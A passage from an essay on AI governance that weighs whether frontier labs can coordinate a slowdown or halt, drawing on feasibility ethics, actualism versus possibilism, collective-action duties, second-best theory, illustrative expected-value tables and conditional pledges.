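People who take the companies at their word see a real dilemma, in which each would slow down if the others did. If they are right, companies would be expected to take the precautions that protect themselves, keep any lone pause short, and accept much stricter limits once their rivals are bound too. Most of what happened in 2026 fits. OpenAI made this argument on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the post as saying that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, while common rules would let each one know what its rivals had to do. Anthropic's delay fits less well, because it postponed its next model when OpenAI had just drawn level and no rival had promised to wait. The dilemma may be real but less strict than the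 six-step argument assumes, so that a company could still delay by some weeks.

Karpf offers a less flattering explanation. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, and he points out that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic. The company was already ahead when it asked for a slowdown, it wants the government to require tests that it already performs, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside the companies would stay independent. He argues that somebody has to pay them, and that if they earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, they will end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

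If Karpf is right, we would expect companies to support rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, and to lose interest in a slowdown when it starts to hurt them. Some of the evidence fits this too, since the rules that companies accepted in the accord were the ones that burdened them little. Mowshowitz, who is more sympathetic, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

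The charge of self-interest could be made against any company that supports a slowdown. A leader might want to protect its lead, and a company that is behind might want to catch up. Musk, who admitted in November that his company's next model was not as good as Anthropic's best, also supported Amodei's call. If every company has a selfish reason to endorse a slowdown, the endorsements can't show which companies are sincere. But a slowdown can be useful even if the motive is selfish. The companies that made CFCs hoped to sell the substitutes, and the ozone layer still benefited. Karpf's argument is strongest as a warning about who writes the rules, since a company will tend to leave out whatever would hurt it most.

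Another possibility is that coordination has begun but is slow. Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations were starting similar work there. OpenAI's arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may partly address Karpf's worry about evaluators looking for jobs. On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits on capability, and on 4 December Kaplan replied for Anthropic that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. Pachocki was still pressing the idea in an interview published on 7 December: "We must establish a stopping point".

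Rivals who argue in public about how to measure a limit have at least accepted that there should be one. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit or the test for passing it, and neither of its two essays names an outside body to check compliance. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that agreement among all the frontier developers will be difficult. Three months without an agreement is short for diplomacy, since governments took about two years to get from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. But AI capabilities improved considerably during those three months.

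The three explanations mostly agree about 2026 and differ about what comes next:

| If this happens | The dilemma is binding | The calls were self-interested | Coordination is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a much better model | Companies that are waiting resume | The one behind resumes, and the leader asks for limits | Companies keep waiting while they negotiate |
| Congress considers a strict limit on all American companies | They support it if China is not about to overtake them | Each supports only the parts that hurt its rivals | They support it and help to define it |
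| Companies set a limit themselves | They leave it vague or soon break it | They set it above anything they planned to build | They set a low first limit and let outsiders check it |

The evidence that companies can coordinate is fairly good for inspection but poor for slowing down. They have let outsiders inspect them and have stopped dangerous training runs after accidents, but none has publicly accepted a limit that would keep it behind a rival for long. Anthropic's delay will be a useful test, because the company will have to decide whether it has made enough progress on safety while its competitors train their next models.

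## Does "it cannot be stopped" imply "so shape it"?

Suppose the talks about common limits on AI fail, Anthropic resumes work on its next model, and everyone comes to agree that somebody will build superintelligence. Many people would then move straight from the forecast in step 5 of the argument to the advice in step 6, that we should choose the best remaining outcome. Taken literally, the advice is hard to dispute, since nobody can choose an outcome that isn't available. But a forecast that nobody will stop doesn't establish which outcomes are available, or to whom.

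### What "cannot" means

Philosophers often hold that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, defend this principle and note that when it rules out the best option, it also "rules in" lesser ones. If I have carelessly missed the last plane that would get me to a friend's wedding, I ought to call and apologise. Advice to shape AI has the same structure, since it treats a halt as the best option but infeasible, and shaping as the lesser option that remains.

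Whether a halt is like the missed plane depends on what makes something feasible. Brennan and Southwood reject bare possibility as too weak a test, because someone with no medical training could in principle succeed at brain surgery by luck. They also reject likelihood, because a father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of watching his daughter's hockey game, even though going is feasible for him. They define feasibility as a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". By this definition the surgery is infeasible because the untrained person would probably fail, but the father's unwillingness to try doesn't make going to the game infeasible.

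People who say that AI cannot be stopped may mean that a halt would fail if tried, because cheap training and hidden chips would defeat any agreement. They may also mean that a halt will not be tried, because presidents and chief executives prefer to keep their lead. Much of the pessimism in 2026 is of the second kind. President Trump, for example, said that he would not put on the brakes, not that inspectors would be unable to find Chinese data centres.

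The difference matters most when the speaker is one of the people who could stop. The father can't excuse himself by saying that, since he isn't going to the game, reading the newspaper is the best option left. But his daughter can sensibly predict that he won't come, and so ask a neighbour for a lift. The American and Chinese governments are much more like the father, while a small country with no AI industry is in the daughter's position and has good reason to prepare for a technology it cannot prevent.

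Brennan and Southwood's test, which asks whether an action would succeed if tried, gives odd results for large groups. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, imagines everyone on Earth touching their nose next Tuesday. Nearly everyone would succeed if everyone tried, so the action passes the test, but it hardly seems feasible, because billions of people could not learn that they are supposed to do it. Stemplowska therefore also requires that some conceivable incentive would lead each person to do their part, and that each person can know what their part is.

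A halt on AI does better on the second condition than the nose-touching does. Perhaps a dozen companies are at the frontier, their leaders know one another, and MIRI has already written down what each government would have to do. A halt may also meet the first condition, but that is less reassuring because Stemplowska allows even immortality as an incentive, so an action can be feasible on her account and still be extremely unlikely.

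Planning requires more than a yes or no answer on whether a halt is feasible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use two tests. As Stemplowska describes them, the categorical test rules out only what conflicts with hard constraints, which nobody could overcome. The comparative test ranks the remaining options by how likely they would be to succeed if the actors tried, given soft constraints such as habits and institutions, which people can change. Physics does not rule out a halt. Public opinion, the current lack of inspectors and the two governments' mutual distrust make one harder, but all three could change.

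### Planning around your own failures

Planning on an option may be a mistake even if the option is feasible. In the standard example, a student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper. If the professor agrees and writes them, the student gets a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student asks someone else and gets a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but never writes them, the student gets no job. The professor could write the comments after agreeing, but would not.

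According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), actualists think the professor should decline because of what would actually happen if the professor agreed. Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course available. Both views have awkward consequences, since possibilism can require the first step towards a disaster and actualism seems to let people escape a duty by being unreliable.

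Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in 1986, concluded that the professor ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their explanation that the answer depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to". If we ask only about saying yes, we compare it with what the professor would do instead, but if we ask about the whole period, we compare complete courses of action, and the best is to say yes and write.

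A treaty to halt AI could be a case of this kind. It might be best to sign the treaty and keep it, second best to shape the technology without a treaty, and worst to sign and then cheat, since a party that kept the treaty would lose its lead to a secret project. An actualist who expected the signatories to cheat would tell them not to sign.

Possibilists can reasonably reply that what someone ought to do without qualification differs from what they ought to do given that they will fail to do that. On this view, the two governments ought to sign and comply, and if they aren't going to comply, they ought to shape the technology instead. An adviser who knows they won't comply may do best to recommend shaping it. But then "so shape it" is advice for governments that are going to do wrong, and following it doesn't show that they did nothing wrong.

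This dispute is about an agent's own future choices. A single company doesn't control its rivals, so actualists and possibilists can agree that it should take their likely behaviour into account. They disagree about how far the company should trust itself. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Building carefully and stopping in time may be better than never building, but building and failing to stop may be worse. Anyone who rejects a halt because states would break their promises should therefore also ask whether developers would keep theirs, since shaping depends on developers giving up a lead when it is most valuable.

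### Out of reach for each, within reach for all

In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) works out what a group's duty requires of its members, using the example of four removal men who drop a piano, trapping a child. The company ought to lift the piano, which the men can do together, but no individual ought to, because none can lift it alone. Each man's duty is to lift his share unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others won't. He also has a duty to try to persuade the others to lift.

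Sometimes no single company can bring about a halt, but all of them together can. "We cannot stop it" may therefore be true of each company but false of the whole group. Brennan and Southwood argue that the "we" who ought to do something must be the same "we" for whom it is feasible, and they warn that people often say "we" when they have some other group in mind. Grace similarly criticizes people who plan only for the United States or the AI safety community.

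Acting together still has to be possible in practice. Lawford-Smith derives a group's abilities from those of its members, and doubts that the German army could have overthrown Hitler. The army had the weapons and training, but any soldier who started to organise a coup would probably have confided in an informant and been killed. Leaders of AI companies face no comparable risk when they propose a halt. They can speak to each other publicly, although antitrust law limits what they may agree to.

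Stemplowska discusses another case, from the philosopher David Estlund. A patient will die without surgery, but surgery without stitches would make the death agonising. Slice can cut and Patch can stitch, but each will go golfing whatever the other does. Neither seems to do wrong, since neither could help alone. Stemplowska argues that if they can't communicate and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent, saving the patient isn't feasible for them. If Slice could bring Patch to the operating table, going golfing would be wrong. AI companies can talk to each other, so they can't claim that stopping is infeasible because they are unable to communicate.

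Other people's inaction is a better excuse in some group tasks than in others. Lawford-Smith separates tasks that need everybody, like lifting a piano, from tasks where each contribution helps a little, whatever the others do. Ensuring that nobody ever builds superintelligence requires every capable actor to hold back. Buying time for safety research may not, since even one country's pause greatly lowered the risk in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A company that knows its rivals will continue therefore has an excuse for not achieving a halt, but a weaker excuse for doing nothing to slow development.

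### When believing it makes it true

If each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, pessimism can be partly self-fulfilling. In Grace's game about building a weapon, for example, let p be the chance that everything is destroyed if anybody builds. With the game's payoffs, a player does better to hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 0.9/p − 1.

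| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back | Can pessimism make itself true? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No confidence is enough | No, both build anyway |
| 50% | 80% | Yes |
| 60% | 50% | Yes |
| 75% | 20% | Only if it is very strong |
| 95% | None | No, neither builds |

In the row with a 60% chance of destruction, the outcome depends on what the players believe about each other, even though the payoffs stay the same. Both build if each thinks the other is 40% likely to hold back, and neither builds if each thinks the other is 70% likely to. Either way, each player sees its pessimism or optimism confirmed. At 30% and 95%, the players' beliefs about each other make no difference.

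The "collective fatalism" that Martin noticed in the industry could be harmful because the fatalists include people who decide whether to build. Pessimism in a commentator who has no influence over them does no such harm. But a change of mood in one company isn't enough, because a firm that becomes optimistic about its rivals while they remain pessimistic will stop alone.

Beliefs can also affect whether a halt would work if tried. Governments that think a halt is hopeless won't pay for research on verification, and without that research nobody will be able to check whether countries are complying. The research takes years, so pessimism today can make a halt infeasible later, even if everyone is more hopeful by then. Some obstacles would remain whatever governments believed, such as small hidden clusters and algorithms that people already know.

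In the comments on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Holly Elmore and Carl Shulman disagree about what campaigners should demand. Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that when people call a moratorium unrealistic, "we weaken our position and make that more true". She wants campaigners to demand a pause now, without qualifications. Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, replies that the full demand should be for an agreement between states, not a pause by the United States alone. Elmore is probably right that public demands affect what politicians consider realistic. Her point is compatible with Shulman's, since campaigners can boldly demand an international agreement too.

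Matthew Barnett, commenting on the same post, doubts that there is a coordination problem. He argues that an AI catastrophe would kill the engineers and investors along with everyone else, and that the benefits of AI would spread widely, so each laboratory already weighs most of what society would weigh. He thinks laboratories move fast because they judge the risks and benefits differently from their critics. If so, expectations about rivals matter little, and critics should argue about the size of the danger. This explains some of the disagreement, but a founder faces the same risk of death as everyone else and stands to gain far more than most people, including billions of dollars and a place in history.

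### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Individuals and companies often use the forecast to justify their own part in the work. Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover points out that an applicant to be a hired killer could say the same. Few of us would accept the excuse from the killer, but it is hard to answer if we judge acts only by their consequences.

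Glover's most promising answer is that hiring someone else rarely cancels all the effects of a scientist's refusal, if we count side effects. The scientist who refuses may find more useful work, which the replacement might not have looked for. Refusing on principle can also make the research less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who instead takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

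These effects don't always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. Glover describes an obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. An engineer at an AI company may be in a similar position, but the head of a leading laboratory isn't, because rivals, staff and governments notice what the laboratory does.

When a company leaves the field, its competitors may replace all, some or none of its effort. Suppose five equal companies are 36 months from a dangerous system, and progress is proportional to their total effort. If one leaves and the others take over all its staff, chips and customers, the system still arrives after 36 months. If they take over three quarters, total effort falls by 5% and the system arrives after about 38 months. If they take over none, it arrives after 45 months.

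Another of Glover's arguments suggests that even two months can matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that when harms add up in this way, each person is responsible for a share, even if that share is too small to notice by itself.

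The comparison with a job is also too generous to the companies. Glover's scientist fills a vacancy that exists whether or not he applies, but a new AI laboratory adds a competitor. In Gan's model, a third racing laboratory made the race shorter and more dangerous. Unless somebody else was about to found that laboratory, its founder could not claim that it would have existed anyway.

Founders usually add that they will be more careful than whoever would take their place. This is the best form of the defence because it claims that their involvement makes things better, not just that it makes no difference. One company could be more careful than all the rest, but they can't all be, and each has a strong motive to believe that it is.

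If anyone who refuses the work would be fully replaced by someone no better, refusing changes neither when the technology arrives nor how dangerous it is. Someone who judges only by results could then object only to the work's side effects. Others will think that what a person does matters as well as what happens, which is why we still blame the hired killer even if another would have taken the job. Brennan and Southwood take a position in between. They think feasibility limits what we ought to do much more than how we ought to think about what we do, so it might be right for an engineer to take the job but not to feel comfortable about it.

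### When a step in the right direction makes things worse

People who accept that a complete halt is out of reach often want to get as close to one as they can, but doing so can be a mistake. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an ideal requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

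For example, a hypothetical factory has a monopoly on a product that costs 2 a unit to make, and each unit does 6 of harm through pollution. Buyers who already have Q units would pay 12 − Q for one more. The ideal combines competition with a pollution tax of 6. The table gives the total benefit to society after subtracting production costs and pollution harm.

| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
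| **No tax** | 7.5 | −10 |
| **Tax** | 6 | 8 |

The monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, which also limits pollution. Breaking up the monopoly without a tax doubles output from 5 units to 10, and the added pollution does more harm than the extra goods are worth. Taxing the monopolist cuts output from 5 units to 2, which is too low. Either reform alone makes things worse, but doing both gives the best outcome.

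Restraint on AI can go wrong in the same way. If a careful developer stops and careless ones don't, the world is closer to a halt in one respect, but the careless developers are left at the frontier. A pause on training alone could also end in a larger jump in capabilities than a pause that covered chips and experiments too.

Shulman makes this kind of objection to an American pause, arguing that without an agreement it would narrow the gap with China and leave neither country time to spare for safety when it mattered most. A commenter, Larks, describes three ways this could be wrong. China might gain such a large lead that it had more time for caution than anyone had before, it might see less reason to hurry and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman sees some truth in the last but still expects the gap to close. His view seems more likely for a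 long pause, but neither offers measurements.

The theory implies that we can't judge a measure by how closely it resembles the ideal, but not that partial restraint usually does harm. The same applies to shaping. Better security would be part of any ideal arrangement, but it could make things worse in a world that relies on the threat of sabotage.

### What a failed attempt costs

Whether to try for a halt therefore depends partly on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose that a successful halt gives a 90% chance of a good outcome, a failed attempt gives 60%, and shaping alone gives 70%. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it gives an overall chance of

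p × 90% + (1 − p) × 60%.

This is more than 70% when p is more than one third. A government that put the chance of success at 20% should not try, since it would get 66%. At 50% it should try, since it would get 75%.

More generally, if G is the chance of a good outcome after a successful halt, F the chance after a failed attempt and S the chance from shaping alone, trying is better when p is greater than (S − F)/(G − F). With G at 90% and S at 70%, the result depends heavily on F:

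| Chance of a good outcome after a failed attempt | Chance of success needed to justify trying |
|---|---|
| 70% | Any chance at all |
| 65% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |

In the top row, a failed attempt does no harm, because everyone can go back to shaping as before. It might even help if the negotiations left behind inspectors and a hotline. F could then be higher than 70%, and trying for a halt would be worthwhile even with no chance of success. In the bottom row, a state may have stopped first and lost its lead to a reckless rival.

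Someone who thinks a halt is unlikely should therefore still ask how much harm a failed attempt would do. Suppose an attempt is already under way, with a 10% chance of success and F at 60%. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point improves the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.3 points. Making failure less harmful, so that F rises by one point, improves it by 0.9 points, three times as much.

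Shulman warns campaigners about goals that make failure much worse and success only slightly more likely. Suppose a country keeps developing AI while it negotiates. It has a 20% chance of securing a halt, and if it fails, the chance of a good outcome is 68%, for 72.4% overall. If it instead stops first to show good faith, the chance of a halt rises to 25%, but the chance of a good outcome after failure drops to 55%. The overall chance falls to about 64%, which is worse than never trying. Stopping first would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a halt to about 50%.

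All these numbers are invented, and people who disagree about AI would choose very different ones. Someone who thinks shaping has a 20% chance of working would prefer to attempt a halt even if its chance of success were very small. But the calculation shows that the move from "it cannot be stopped" to "so shape it" lacks an estimate of how bad a failed attempt would be. Without that estimate, even a well-founded belief that a halt will probably fail doesn't settle the matter.

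### "I will stop if the others do"

A conditional pledge, in which a company promises to stop only if its rivals stop too, is meant to let the company show that it is willing to stop without falling behind. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, suppose the pledge binds both sides once both have signed. If the rival signs, the company gets 3 by signing and 2 by not signing. If the rival doesn't sign, both continue and get 2 whether or not the company signs. Signing is therefore never worse than not signing, whereas stopping alone would give the company 1.

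A pledge's effect depends mostly on whether it is binding. A promise without enforcement may be enough in a trust dilemma, but it changes nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma. A pledge mainly solves the problem of who goes first and doesn't help with checking whether others comply.

Conditional duties have another weakness. In Lawford-Smith's piano example, if every man reasonably expects the others to walk away, each can meet his duty without lifting anything, and the child stays trapped. Conditional pledges can fail in the same way. If five companies each promise to stop once the other four have stopped, all five can keep their promises without ever stopping. The pledges need a common trigger, such as a set date, after the last company has signed, when they all stop together.

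An agreement that takes effect only when every party has signed gives each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't come into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several never have. Suppose each of five companies is 80% likely to sign a pledge, independently of the others. The chance that all five sign is 33%, but the chance that at least four do is 74%. A pledge that needs only four signatures is more than twice as likely to take effect, but it may leave one company to carry on alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on how close that company is to the frontier.

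Conditional pledges are also easy to make insincerely. A company that is sure China will refuse can promise to join a global pause and get credit for the promise without expecting to have to pause. Amodei's December statement in favour of a global pause may be sincere, but we can't tell from the statement alone, because he thought such a pause very unlikely. A pledge is more informative if it specifies what the company would stop, what evidence from its rivals would satisfy it and who would check. A company that has set these terms in advance has fewer excuses for not pausing if its rivals accept.

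The condition can also depend on the danger instead of the rivals. Sharpe doesn't think a pause on all frontier development is feasible yet, or quite warranted, and suggests agreeing now on which warning signs would justify a coordinated global pause. This may be easier to accept because nobody gives up anything today, and a company that thinks AI is safe will expect never to have to stop. But the parties might disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared, especially if it appeared inside one of their laboratories.

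Somebody may still have to move first to make a pledge believable, and a small step can do this with less sacrifice than a full stop. Shulman opposes NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once, but thinks unilateral cuts can be a great gesture of good faith if they leave enough weapons to deter an attack. He warns that evening up the AI race would require a far greater sacrifice than such cuts, so a comparable first step in AI has to be short. Anthropic's 14-day wait qualifies because the company loses at most two weeks with each model if no rival follows.
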